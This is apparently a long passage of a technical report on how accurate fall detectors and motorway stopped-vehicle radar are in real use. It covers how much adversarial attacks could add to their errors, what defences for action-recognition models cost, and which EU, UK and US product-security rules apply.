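The most useful evidence comes from people who carried a detector in daily life and reported their falls. In *A smartphone-based online system for fall detection with alert notifications*, 23 people did this for 90 days each. Their phones detected 27 of the 37 falls they reported, or 73%. In six of the ten missed falls, the phone never registered the minimum jolt of 2 g, and in at least one of those the person wasn't carrying it. In three of the other four, the person had dropped to one knee. The phones flagged 72 events in total, so at most 45 were not falls, or about one for every 46 days of use. With only 37 falls, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 85%.

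Other detectors catch more falls but raise many more false alarms. *Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Using Machine Learning*, which used real falls for both training and testing, reports that its most promising method detected over 80% of them, with one false alarm every two hours. In the same study, a seemingly good specificity of 95.5%, meaning that the detector correctly dismissed 95.5% of the harmless movements it checked, still produced more than five false alarms an hour because the detector made over a hundred checks an hour.

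*Fall Detection in Individuals With Lower Limb Amputations Using Mobile Phones* describes a similar problem. Its model scored 0.992 on a scale where 1 means perfectly separating falls from other movement and 0.5 means guessing. Three people then carried the phone at home for two to seven days. At the setting meant to catch 90% of falls, the model raised 1.0, 4.6 and 1.1 false alarms a day for the three people. None of them fell, so the test could not measure how often the model misses falls at home.

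In *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system*, nine care-home residents wore sensors for a total of 214 hours. The system detected the only fall and raised 10 false alarms. Five young volunteers had no false alarms in nearly 29 hours, but that is too short a period to show that the system works better for younger people. At the care-home rate, 29 hours would produce only 1.3 false alarms on average, and none about a quarter of the time.

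For video, the largest performance gap is between staged falls and real ones. *OmniFall* (2025) uses the F1 score, which combines missed falls and false alarms into one figure out of 100%. A model trained on CMDFall, the largest earlier set of staged falls, scored 93.0% on people in that set it hadn't been trained on and 52.3% on unstaged video. It scored only 16.6% at recognising someone already on the floor. Training on eight staged collections improved the results substantially, so part of the problem is a lack of variety in the training data.

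Broadley, Klenk and colleagues (2018) warned in *Methods for the Real-World Evaluation of Fall Detection Technology* that detectors developed on simulated falls perform poorly on real ones. *Beyond Simulated Benchmarks* (2026) reached much the same conclusion for wearable sensors, though it had only one clinically verified set of real falls to test on.

The evidence for the newest designs is even weaker. The prototype that Junca and Junca tested detected 4 of 9 staged falls, which is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 14% to 79%. The people falling were team members much younger than the intended users, and the camera had the floor in view on only one of eight days.

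### Breakdowns on the motorway

The data for England's motorways are better because the regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), publishes the results of regular tests of National Highways' stopped-vehicle radar. These results are a good guide to ordinary errors in road monitoring, although the radar doesn't recognise actions. Testers review 24 hours of camera footage from each stretch of road, note every vehicle that stops, and check whether the radar raised an alert.

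| Results | Stopped vehicles detected (target: at least 80%) | Alerts that were false (target: under 15%) | Average time to alert (target: 20 seconds or less) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 67.5% | 63.8% to 83.5%, by region | 43 to 65 seconds in four of five regions |
| First three stretches after a software fix | 91% to 97% | 1% to 10% | 5.8 to 9.7 seconds |
| 2024, 12 stretches | 86% | 6% | 12.9 seconds |
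| 2025, 25 stretches | 85% | 5% | 16.2 seconds |

The 2022 figures are from Highways Magazine's *Smart motorway failings 'simply unacceptable'*. ORR said at the time that National Highways had finished installing the radar six months early, so it had little chance to apply lessons from the first sites. The results ORR published after the software fix suggest that most false alerts had an ordinary technical cause.

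The later figures come from ORR's *Fourth annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2026). In the 2025 tests, 926 vehicles stopped and the radar detected 786. ORR reports that the radar detected 88% of those 786 within 20 seconds, which is only about 75% of all the vehicles that stopped. *SVD performance worsening, new data suggests* (Ames, 2025) had criticised the previous year's report for also leaving undetected vehicles out of this percentage.

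Some local systems also perform below the national averages. One stretch of the M1 missed the detection target three years running, and in 2024 its radar detected only 69% of stopped vehicles. Ames also quotes the president of the AA, a motoring organisation, as saying that the system on a section of the M62 failed for almost a month.

Distance alone can cause many misses. *A Systematic Evaluation of Infrastructure-Based Radar System for Highway Traffic Monitoring* (2026) tested how well a roadside radar detects individual vehicles, which is a different task from action recognition. The radar detected 73% of vehicles at 30 to 60 metres but only 33% at the far end of its range.

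### How many attacks would double the missed falls?

Suppose 1,000 monitored homes have 300 falls a year between them, and the detectors catch 95%. They miss 15 falls without any attack. Now suppose an attack defeats 90% of the detections that would otherwise have been correct. Each attacked fall adds 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 missed falls on average, so it would take about 17.5 attacked falls a year to add another 15. In general, the share of falls that attackers would have to target to double the misses is:

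$$\frac{1-s}{s\,a}$$

Here s is the share of falls the detector normally catches and a is the share of those detections that the attack defeats. The total number of falls cancels out, which is helpful because 300 is only an illustrative figure. The 95% is also illustrative, and the field results change the answer a great deal:

| Falls normally detected | Basis | Missed without an attack | Attacked falls needed to double the misses |
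|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Illustrative | 15 | 17.5 |
| 80% | Worn sensor, real falls | 60 | 83 |
| 73% | Phones in daily life | 81 | 123 |
| 44% | Thermal camera, nine staged falls | 167 | Impossible, even if every fall is attacked |

At 0.3 falls per home per year, an attacker who can't predict falls would have to keep the attack running all year in about 58 of the 1,000 homes to reach even 17.5 attacked falls. The assumed success rate of 90% is also high for most physical attacks. The printed textures described earlier succeeded about 30% of the time, though the radio-reflecting panel did better than 90% when it was a metre from the transmitter.

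The table also shows that attacks matter more as detectors improve. When a detector misses more than half of all falls, its manufacturer should work on ordinary accuracy first. If it reaches 95% accuracy, far fewer attacks could undo the same proportion of that progress.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, approach the comparison from the buyer's side. Models trained to resist attacks are usually somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs, so the buyer has to decide how much accuracy to give up. If p is the share of inputs that are attacked, A is the ordinary model's accuracy, and an attacked error costs r times as much as an ordinary one, their model implies that the most accuracy worth giving up is:

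$$z=\frac{p\,r\,A}{1-p+p\,r}$$

When both kinds of error cost the same, r is 1 and this reduces to z = pA. In Raff and colleagues' example, the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacked. A robust model must then be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using. The calculation leaves out the cost of training the robust model. It also assumes that every attack fools the ordinary model and that the robust model is as accurate on attacked inputs as on ordinary ones. Both assumptions favour the robust model.

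If somebody attacked one of the 300 falls, it would be worth giving up at most about 0.3 percentage points of accuracy for robustness. If that attacked fall did ten times as much harm as an ordinary missed one, the limit would be about 3 points. This harm ratio, r, therefore matters as much as the number of attacks, and it is much harder to estimate.

Even the harm from an ordinary missed alert is uncertain. *Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults*, a review of studies in hospitals and long-term care, found no confirmation that detection systems reduce falls or injuries. That isn't very surprising, because an alarm can't prevent the fall that sets it off, and its main benefit is getting help sooner. In the English care homes that used Nobi lamps, alerts brought staff about eight minutes sooner on average, but for someone who lives alone the difference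 could be many hours.

### Why the average misleads

Even if attacks are rare overall, they can greatly increase the risk to the person targeted. Suppose an attacker targets one of the 1,000 residents. The chance that the detector misses her next fall rises from 5% to 90.5%, but the expected total for all the homes rises only from 15 missed falls a year to about 15.3, so nobody looking at the total would notice.

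An attacker can also choose when to attack. Ordinary misses happen whether or not a carer is in the next room, and some of the falls the phones missed were drops to one knee. An abuser can run the attack on a weekend when nobody is due to visit. This is why r could be well above 1. Raff and colleagues make a similar point about bank loans. A bank can often recover money lent by mistake, but a fraudster who planned the mistake may already have moved the money out of reach.

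The average is also a poor guide when many homes can fail together. A million homes with the same fall and detection rates would have 300,000 falls a year, of which the detectors would miss 15,000. If those misses were independent, the total would typically vary by only about 120 from year to year. But if someone who controls the supplier's updates turned off detection everywhere for one week, about 5,770 falls would raise no alert, adding roughly 5,480 missed falls to the year's total.

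If this happened once a century, it would add only about 55 missed falls a year on average, but that average wouldn't help anyone plan for the week itself. The attacker could also trigger false alarms in every home at once. If 1% of the alarms led to an emergency call, the emergency services would receive 10,000 calls within minutes.

Many systems can fail at once without a perturbation, or even an attacker. A faulty update could do the same damage, and the M62 outage is a small, ordinary example. An attack that uses a patterned cushion or a reflecting panel spreads very slowly, because somebody has to put one in each home. To affect every home at once, a fault or an attack would have to come through the update system, a shared cloud model or the training data. The training data is the most relevant of these to adversarial machine learning, because altering it could put the same backdoor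 in every copy of a model.

### When false alerts outnumber real ones

Suppose a road has 10 incidents a day, and the system detects 9 of them and raises 50 false alarms. Then 9 of 59 alerts are real, or about 15%. If an attacker induces another 100 false alarms, the share falls to 9 of 159, or about 6%. The system still detects 9 incidents, but operators must check almost 18 alerts on average to find each one.

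The starting point is only slightly worse than the 2022 record of England's worst region, where about 16% of alerts were real. An average stretch had 37 stopped vehicles a day. The 2025 radar system detected about 31 of them and raised fewer than two false alerts, so about 95% of its alerts were real. Adding 100 false alerts a day would reduce that share to about 24%. An attacker would have to induce about 157 a day to reduce it to the worst region's 16%.

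The effect on operators depends heavily on timing. If each alert takes a minute to check, 100 extra alerts spread over a day add an hour and 40 minutes of work and delay real alerts very little. If they all arrive together and one operator checks them in random order, a real alert among them waits about 50 minutes on average. An attacker who wants to hide a particular breakdown would do better with one well-timed burst than by spreading the alerts out.

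Home alarms can have a worse ratio of real to false alarms because falls are rare. In the phone study, at least 27 of the 72 flagged events (38%) were real falls, but participants fell about 6.5 times a year each. If the same phones raised false alarms at the same rate in the example's 1,000 homes, where people fall 0.3 times a year, as few as 3% of alarms could be real. With so many false alarms, an abuser who wants relatives to stop believing the alarm might hardly need to interfere with it.

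### Would a real attacker use a perturbation?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that attackers usually have easier options than adversarial examples. Their best-known example is a stop sign. Researchers had shown that stickers on a sign could fool the kind of model used in self-driving cars, but designing the stickers takes expertise, and they might not work on a different model. An attacker could instead knock the sign over, which requires no expertise and always hides it. Signs also get knocked over by accident, so the car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

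They apply the same reasoning to number plates. If a specially designed plate caused the software to misread it, the wrong ticket could be challenged and a person could then examine the photograph. Mud or a retractable cover would work better, because it would stop both the software and a human reviewer from reading the plate.

An attacker can also do nothing and wait for the model to make a mistake. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack, because any model with errors on its test set is vulnerable to it. The claimant who repeats a staged fall until the detector misses one is doing the same thing. If each fall had an independent 73% chance of detection, the claimant would need fewer than four attempts on average, compared with 20 at a 95% chance.

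In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) found no incident in the AI Incident Database that resulted from an adversarial example. A gradient shows how each small change to an input would affect a model's error, and many adversarial attacks depend on it. They also examined web pages from a security company's phishing detector, which was uncertain about 9,000 pages in July 2022 alone. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data, and among the rest they found evasion tricks that had been known for decades.

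In a 2021 competition, teams tried to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team submitted its solution first, and the winners submitted last. The number of queries, which most attack research counts, is therefore a poor measure of how much human effort an attack takes.

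*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still reports that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade network intrusion detection. But it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it isn't independent confirmation.

### How well do the replies hold up?

Gilmer and colleagues accept that a subtle attack may be easier to deny and may go undiscovered for longer, but they found no convincing case in which an attacker needed the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original. In a home, many simple methods are also easy to deny. A carer who stays in the room to suppress a radar alert can say they were there to help, and when the detector misses a fall by chance, there is no tampering to discover.

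Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, adds in a dissenting passage that security depends on whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models, as well as on how common they are. This seems right for fall detectors, because a carer who wants to hide a resident's next fall can't rely on a 27% chance of an ordinary miss, let alone a 5% chance. As detectors improve, waiting for a mistake becomes less practical, and a reliable hidden attack becomes more attractive by comparison.

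An attacker who never computes a gradient can still fool a model. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best. The radio-reflecting panel also needed no gradients or knowledge of the target model. Apruzzese and colleagues' title is therefore narrower than it may sound, because attackers who prefer simple methods may still target the model.

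Attacks are getting easier to design. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) describes an AI agent built to break published defences against adversarial examples. The agent broke 18 of 24 defences written as exercises, but only 9 of 51 in real research code. Newer models would probably do better than these March 2025 results, and attackers may soon be able to use an AI subscription for work that once required a specialist.

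Even if AI makes these attacks easier to design, a burglar still has to get a panel into someone's bedroom or gain access to the video stream. AI may also make competing methods easier, such as finding a security flaw in the camera's software. Its help is most worrying where the attacker already has access to the model and lacks only the skill.

Such access may be easier to get than it seems. According to *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), real evasion attacks have tended to start with unlimited queries to the model or with leaked information about it. An attacker who bought an identical home alarm could query it without limit. Raff and colleagues describe a similar case, in which researchers reverse-engineered Cylance's antivirus software and found that adding certain harmless-looking text to malicious files made the software classify them as safe. Raff and colleagues are generally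 sceptical about robust models, but they consider them one of the few workable remedies in that case because anyone could obtain the product.

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* surveyed 271 practitioners and found that all the threat models it examined apply to systems in use, but that researchers often assume attackers have more information than they usually would.

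The most serious objection is that a successful attack on a detector may leave no record. The AI Incident Database can include only incidents that somebody has noticed. The phishing sample has a similar weakness. It consisted of pages that made the detector uncertain, so it would have missed any page that an attack had made the detector confidently label as safe. On whether real attackers compute gradients, Apruzzese and colleagues say in their slides, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

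A supplier would probably notice if detection stopped everywhere. The 1,000 homes in the example normally produce about five and a half genuine fall alerts a week, so the chance of a week with none is about 0.4%. A single home produces only 0.285 a year, so even with a working detector it has a 75% chance of going a whole year without one. A lack of alerts from one home is therefore almost no evidence that someone has attacked its detector.

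In the motorway test, separate camera footage showed that the radar missed 140 of 926 stopped vehicles, or 15%. That is the upper limit on successful attempts to hide a stopped vehicle from the radar during the test, and faults or poor coverage could easily explain all 140 misses. Private homes usually have no second recording to check, so the number of hidden attacks there has no comparable limit.

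## What protection works, and what do the rules require?

Researchers can make action recognition models harder to fool, but this usually makes the models less accurate or slower. None of the studies below tested a defence on falls in a real home or on a working road camera, and some did not test attacks designed to get around the defence. Ordinary measures outside the model, such as authenticated video and a call button, stop more of the attackers described earlier than changing the model does. Most product-security law also deals with measures of this kind. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is the clearest exception, but it does not apply yet.

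### Training on attacked examples

In adversarial training, the software repeatedly searches for a perturbation that fools the current model, then adjusts the model to give the right answer anyway:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the model's internal values, and 𝔼 is the average over the training data. The inner part is the problem an attacker solves, and the outer part is the developer's response. Training this way takes longer and usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs, but the finished model runs as fast as before.

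Diao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Human Activity Recognition via Black-box Attack*, tried to avoid that cost for skeletons. The paper extends their work on BASAR, the attack that needs only the model's top label. Their mixed-manifold training separates attacked motions that a human body could make from those it couldn't:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mu_c L_c+\mu_{on}L_{on}+\mu_{off}L_{off}\big]$$

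L_c is the loss on clean motions, L_on is the loss on attacked motions that look natural, and L_off is the loss on attacked motions that may change bone lengths or exceed joint limits. The weights μ add up to 1. Diao and colleagues expected the natural-looking attacked motions to work like extra training data and the others to make the model more robust.

The test used HDM05, a set of 2,337 recordings of 130 actions by five people. The table shows accuracy on clean motions, then accuracy under a 200-step SMART attack by someone with full knowledge of the model. TRADES is an established form of adversarial training designed for images.

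| Model | Ordinary training | TRADES | Mixed-manifold training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-GCN | 87.2%, then 0.6% | 85.8%, then 65.8% | 91.0%, then 62.3% |
| MS-G3D | 94.4%, then 1.5% | 90.0%, then 84.3% | 93.8%, then 84.8% |
| SGN | 94.1%, then 22.6% | 91.2%, then 36.5% | 93.9%, then 48.4% |
| FR-HEAD | 93.4%, then 4.9% | 93.0%, then 76.3% | 93.2%, then 75.9% |

TRADES protects three of the four models about as well as mixed-manifold training does. The main advantage of mixed-manifold training is that it lowers clean accuracy by at most 0.6 points, while TRADES lowers it by up to 4.4. The explanation is also reasonably well supported. When Diao and colleagues left the natural motions out of ST-GCN's training, its clean accuracy fell to 85.3%, but its accuracy under attack barely changed.

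They also tested the defence against an attacker who adapts to it. Some defences only seem to work because they mislead the attacker's search, so this attack averaged its search direction over several randomly varied copies of each motion. It lowered accuracy by only 0.4 to 2.0 points more than ordinary SMART. (The paper gives ST-GCN's accuracy under this attack as 46.4%, which must be a misprint if the fall was 0.4 points from 62.3%.)

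The results for a variant trained on BASAR's motions are harder to trust. ST-GCN's accuracy under the SMART attack rose from 47.5% to 92.6% when the attacker had 200 steps instead of 50. More steps shouldn't help the defender, and 92.6% is higher than the model's 91.2% accuracy with no attack.

Mixed-manifold training also forced a query-based attacker to make cruder changes. To fool ST-GCN after this training, a version of BASAR without its step for keeping poses natural had to change bone lengths by 48% on average, compared with 0.7% without the training. A simple check of bone lengths could reject changes that large.

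HDM05 is much cleaner than data from a home, and Diao and colleagues left noisier datasets out of their defence tests. They also split the recordings at random, so the same five people probably appear in both training and testing. Cao and colleagues found that adversarial training only slightly weakened ISAAC-K, which is another reason not to expect 60% to 85% accuracy against every attack.

### Smoothing and cleaning the input

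Randomised smoothing runs the model on many noisy copies of an input and uses the most common answer:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\;P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Here η is random noise, σ sets its strength and c is a possible label. If one label wins by a wide enough margin, no perturbation below a certain size can change the answer. Smoothing's guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows all about the defence, but it covers only small perturbations. A reflecting panel that drowns out a fall, or a large printed pattern, would usually change the input far more than the guarantee allows.

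Input transformation is meant to damage the perturbation before it reaches the model, for example by cropping or rotating the picture. *Correction-based Defense Against Adversarial Video Attacks via Discretization-Enhanced Video Compressive Sensing* (Song, Cong and colleagues, 2024) describes SecVid, a more elaborate version for video. A neural network turns each frame into a description made mostly of zeros. The software then replaces each part of the description with the nearest of 1,024 stock values, which destroys fine detail in the perturbation. A second network, trained to preserve the frame's content and keep neighbouring frames consistent, rebuilds the frame.

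Song and colleagues compared SecVid with other defences on two models, C3D and I3D, and two datasets of human action videos. They used only attacked videos that the unprotected model misclassified, so the success rate without a defence would be zero. The ranges cover every combination of model and dataset, and those in the second column also cover five kinds of attack.

| Defence | Attacked videos classified correctly | Accuracy lost on clean videos | Running time |
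|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 38–65% | 0–2.1 points | About the same |
| Cropping, rotating and similar changes | 0–50% | 20.2–29.2 points | About the same |
| Randomised smoothing | 6–32% | 8.2–33.8 points | About the same |
| DiffPure, which removes noise with a diffusion model | 54–71% | 4.7–7.9 points | 43 to 74 times as long |
| SecVid | 79–100% | 2.2–4.6 points | 1.7 to 4.4 times as long |

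SecVid's delay would hardly matter to a fall alarm. Its longest average time was 34 milliseconds per video, while the Junca and Junca prototype waits 15 seconds after a trigger to finish its clip. SecVid was timed on a powerful graphics card, though, and would run slower on a cheap camera.

The loss of accuracy is more serious. In the previous section's example, a buyer should give up at most about 3 points, even if an attacked fall did ten times the usual harm. Adversarial training stays within that limit here, but SecVid exceeds it with C3D. (Accuracy across dozens of actions is only a rough guide to accuracy on falls.)

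SecVid's high success rates also come from tests against attacks that weren't designed to defeat it. Song and colleagues describe one test as adaptive, but that attack only covered 5% of each frame with a square of random noise. SecVid still classified 72% to 89% of those videos correctly. A real adaptive attacker would include SecVid in the search for a perturbation. The step that picks the nearest stock value hinders this search, but the attacker could replace it with a smooth approximation. Until someone tries that, the 79% to 100% range is probably too optimistic for an attacker who has bought and studied the product.

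### Detecting an attack

A detector leaves the action model alone and looks for signs that someone has tampered with its input. Mumcu and Yilmaz (2024), in *Multimodal Attack Detection for Action Recognition Models*, get a second opinion from CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. CLIP compares 32 frames of the video with every action label. The software averages the results, turns them into probabilities and measures how far they disagree with the action model:

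$$\alpha=\tfrac12\big[D_{KL}(p_a\|p_c)+D_{KL}(p_c\|p_a)\big]$$

Here p_a is the action model's set of probabilities, p_c is CLIP's, and D_KL is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If the action model assigns a very high probability to "sitting" but CLIP scores "falling" as a much better match, α is high and the detector raises a warning.

Mumcu and Yilmaz report results as AUC, the area under the curve that plots attacks caught against false warnings at every threshold. AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen attacked video scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half, so guessing would score 0.5.

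The better version of the detector averaged 0.911 across four attacks on four action models, with a low of 0.837. A version that used the action model's probabilities unchanged averaged 0.736, and the best earlier method averaged 0.645. The better version treats the chosen label as certain, which helps because some attacks cause the action model to give wrong labels with low confidence. Against the flickering-light attack, which was added in software, it scored 0.870 to 0.906. It processed 78 frames a second even on an old graphics card.

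A buyer can't work out from a high AUC how many false warnings to expect. Suppose the operator sets the threshold so that 5% of clean clips trigger a warning. A camera that classifies consecutive ten-second clips produces 8,640 clips a day, and so 432 false warnings. A system that checks only unusual moments would produce far fewer. At the same setting, the 395 clips of ordinary life from the Junca and Junca test would produce about 20.

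The clean test videos were also unusually easy, because Mumcu and Yilmaz kept only those that the action model had classified correctly. In real use, the detector would often disagree with the action model because of an ordinary mistake. Even so, a fall alarm that asked "Are you okay?" whenever the two models disagreed might catch some falls that nobody had tried to hide.

The attacker in these tests knew everything about the action model but didn't try to fool CLIP. Mumcu and Yilmaz acknowledge that an attack on both models could succeed. The two models may also agree on a wrong answer without an attack designed to fool both, for example if a wall sign leads both to classify someone as resting.

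### What defences cost on Wi-Fi

The Wi-Fi evaluation by Gopalakrishnan and Hailes gives less encouraging results. They added defences to the same five kinds of model, then attacked the defended models in software with full knowledge of them, using perturbations with 10% of the signal's energy. The figures are averages for activity recognition.

| Defence and test | Laboratory data | Commercial devices |
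|---|---|---|
| No defence, clean data (F1 score) | 97% | 87% |
| Adversarial training, clean data | 95% | 84% |
| Adversarial training, under attack | 36% | 9% |
| Randomised smoothing, clean data | 94% | 78% |
| Randomised smoothing, under attack | 29% | 23% |

Subtracting gives only a rough estimate of the accuracy lost, because the first row uses a different measure from the others. Adversarial training seems to lower accuracy by 2 or 3 points, and smoothing by 3 to 9.

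On data from commercial devices, the adversarially trained models did worse under attack than random guessing among the five activities, which would be right 20% of the time. One reason may be that Gopalakrishnan and Hailes trained the models against perturbations with 1% of the signal's energy but tested them against perturbations with 10%. They don't report how undefended models did under exactly the same attack, so the benefit of either defence is hard to judge. These results are also averages, and individual models differed widely, particularly on the laboratory data.

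A buyer could easily misread the guarantees from smoothing. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes report certified accuracy of 82% on laboratory data, much higher than the 29% under attack, probably because the guarantee covers much smaller perturbations than the attack used. The attack also doesn't seem to have averaged over the smoothing noise, as an attacker who knew about the defence might.

Speed depended on the choice of model. On laboratory data, the simplest type needed an estimated 1.12 milliseconds per decision on a small device, compared with 446 milliseconds for LeNet, a compact image-style network. If smoothing used 100 noisy copies, processed one after another, each decision would take about a tenth of a second with the simplest type and 45 seconds with LeNet. Since the simplest type was also the hardest to fool, choosing it may be a better first step than adding a defence. However, it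 needs more memory, about 43 megabytes compared with 12 for LeNet. Storing the model's values less precisely would cut that to a quarter, but might reduce both accuracy and robustness.

Yang, Zou and Xie (2022) raised the same problems earlier in *SecureSense*, noting that a defender doesn't know how strong an attack will be and that adversarial training can prevent a Wi-Fi model from learning its main task properly. Their method trains the model on each recording in its original form, with random noise and with an adversarial perturbation. It averages the model's outputs for these versions and penalises each output for differing from the average. They report a significant improvement, but the main adversarial attack they describe takes a single step, which makes it much easier to resist than the 200-step attack in the later evaluation.

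### Protection outside the model

Yang and colleagues assume an attacker who changes sensor data on the device or on its way to the cloud. The connection to the cloud is easier to secure than the model. The camera can use a secret key to calculate a short code from each frame and a running number, then send the code with the frame. The receiver repeats the calculation. If someone has changed even one pixel, the codes won't match, and if someone replays yesterday's video, the running numbers will be wrong. This stops perturbations and replays equally well, with almost no loss of accuracy.

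An authenticated stream doesn't help if the attacker controls the camera, because the camera will sign false video too. The device should therefore run only software and recognition models that carry the manufacturer's digital signature. A dishonest employee with the signing key could still get past that check, so the manufacturer can require two people to approve each update and send it to a few homes first. In the earlier example of a million homes, turning off detection everywhere for a week added about 5,480 missed falls. If a bad update did the same in only 1% of homes before someone noticed, it would add about 55.

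A device can report every 30 seconds that it is working, and the service can warn somebody when the reports stop. Waiting for ten missed reports would avoid most false alarms from brief Wi-Fi dropouts. That five-minute delay is tolerable for a fall alarm, but it gives a burglar who jams the Wi-Fi plenty of time to break in. A cable or mobile connection is better protection against jamming.

A second kind of sensor in the home, like the radar at the crossing, should be able to raise the alert on its own. It adds its own false alarms, though, and an attacker in the room may be able to fool both sensors, as the clothes that evaded combined visible and thermal detectors did.

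**Safe defaults.** The guaranteed crossing time described earlier should be set in hardware that nobody can change over the network. In a home, the system shouldn't open the front door after detecting a fall until a person has spoken to the resident or seen the room.

**Human review.** Reviewers can find events the software missed only if they also check some material it didn't flag. This is practical for phone-detection cameras. Suppose one driver in 500 is holding a phone and the software misses a tenth of them. Staff who checked 10,000 unflagged photographs would find about two of the missed drivers. They probably wouldn't catch a single driver who had found a way to fool the software, but they would notice if many drivers started using it. Checking unflagged bedroom footage for missed falls would invade residents' privacy and find very little, because falls are so rare.

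A resident who can press a call button doesn't need the model to recognise the fall. No adversarial perturbation affects the button, and it also helps when the model misses a fall without being attacked. It fails if the resident is unconscious or can't reach it, or if somebody has taken it away.

None of this does much when the person receiving the alerts is an abusive partner or neglectful carer. In those cases, it can help to send every alert to a second person and keep a record of who closed each one, which the resident or an independent person can check. These measures have to suit the resident, because for someone in Kate's position, a second recipient chosen by her partner would only be another person watching her.

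| Measure | Home attackers it hinders | Road attackers it hinders | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened model or attack detector | Anyone using a perturbation, including a claimant who stages a fall | Driver or person hiding an act who uses a pattern; intruder who perturbs video | Replay, jamming, changed settings |
| Authenticated stream | Remote criminal who alters data | Network intruder who alters data | Attacks in the scene; a hijacked camera or account |
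| Signed software and staged updates | Remote criminal; outsider who breaks into a supplier | Network intruder; outsider who breaks into a supplier | An insider who can approve updates |
| Loss-of-signal alarm | Burglar with a jammer; anyone who unplugs the device | Intruder who switches cameras off | Replay and perturbations |
| Second kind of sensor | Anyone using a lamp, pattern or panel that affects one sensor | Anyone whose trick affects one sensor | An attacker who can reach both |
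| Safe defaults | Burglar who wants the door released | Network intruder; person causing false incidents | Someone who can change the defaults |
| Human review | Person causing false alarms | Person causing false incidents or fines | Events that nobody reviews |
| Call button | Anyone suppressing the automatic alert | None | A resident who can't use it |
| Second recipient and independent log | Person with legitimate access; care home hiding a fall | Insider who can't edit the log | Recipients who work together |

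### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is the only binding rule here that clearly names adversarial attacks. It requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their protection must include measures against poisoned training data and against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The article also covers ordinary faults and requires manufacturers to state the system's accuracy in its instructions, but it doesn't set a maximum attack success rate.

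The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the management and operation of road traffic. This appears to cover a camera that holds traffic for a slow pedestrian and AI that detects stopped cars so that operators can close a lane. Near-miss analysis, which produces a report long afterwards, is a much weaker fit, and so is a phone-detection camera, whose purpose is enforcement. A radar that follows only fixed rules may not count as AI.

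These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July and moved the start to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as road traffic, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Older systems are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A road authority signing a ten-year contract now should therefore ask for compliance from the start.

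A home fall detector isn't on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses. Article 15 will mainly apply to it if it counts as a medical device and needs assessment by an outside body. Even then, the article's cybersecurity duty covers attacks by "unauthorised third parties", a term that includes a burglar but may not include a partner who owns the account.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers far more products, including most connected cameras, routers and signal controllers. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. From 11 December 2027, they will also have to protect data and software from unauthorised changes, ship products with secure default settings and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. These duties are about conventional security, and the Act mentions adversarial attacks only in its introductory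 recitals, in connection with high-risk AI.

Since 1 August 2025, EU rules have required internet-connected radio equipment to protect networks and personal data, and to guard against fraud if it handles payments. A Wi-Fi motion sensor could meet all these requirements and still classify a fall as walking when somebody places a reflecting panel beside the router.

In the UK, the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act has applied to connected consumer products since 29 April 2024. It bans easily guessed default passwords and requires manufacturers to explain how to report a security problem and how long they will provide updates. The password rule addresses the most common way strangers got into home cameras in the cases described earlier. The rules don't require anyone to test how a recognition model responds to misleading input.

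The US Cyber Trust Mark is a voluntary label for wireless consumer products that meet conventional security criteria. Its lead administrator, UL Solutions, withdrew in December 2025, so buyers can't count on finding labelled products.

Whether a fall detector counts as a medical device depends largely on the purpose its manufacturer states. A lamp sold to call a relative after a fall may not count, while software sold to monitor a patient's illness or guide treatment is more likely to. EU medical-device law requires information security, including protection against unauthorised access, but doesn't mention adversarial inputs. Medical devices are exempt from the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU radio-security rules and the main UK rules, so changing a product's stated purpose can change almost every duty that applies to it.

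In the US, makers of connected medical devices must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reasonable assurance that the devices are secure, and must plan for new vulnerabilities. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA listed model evasion and data poisoning among the threats to consider for devices that use AI. Such guidance doesn't bind manufacturers, but a reviewer may ask about it.

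| Rule | Date | Adversarial inputs |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | 2 December 2027 for road-traffic safety components; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Named |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting since 11 September 2026; main duties from 11 December 2027 | Recitals only |
| EU radio-equipment security rules | Since 1 August 2025 | Not named |
| UK connected-product law | Since 29 April 2024 | Not named |
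| US Cyber Trust Mark | Voluntary | Not named |
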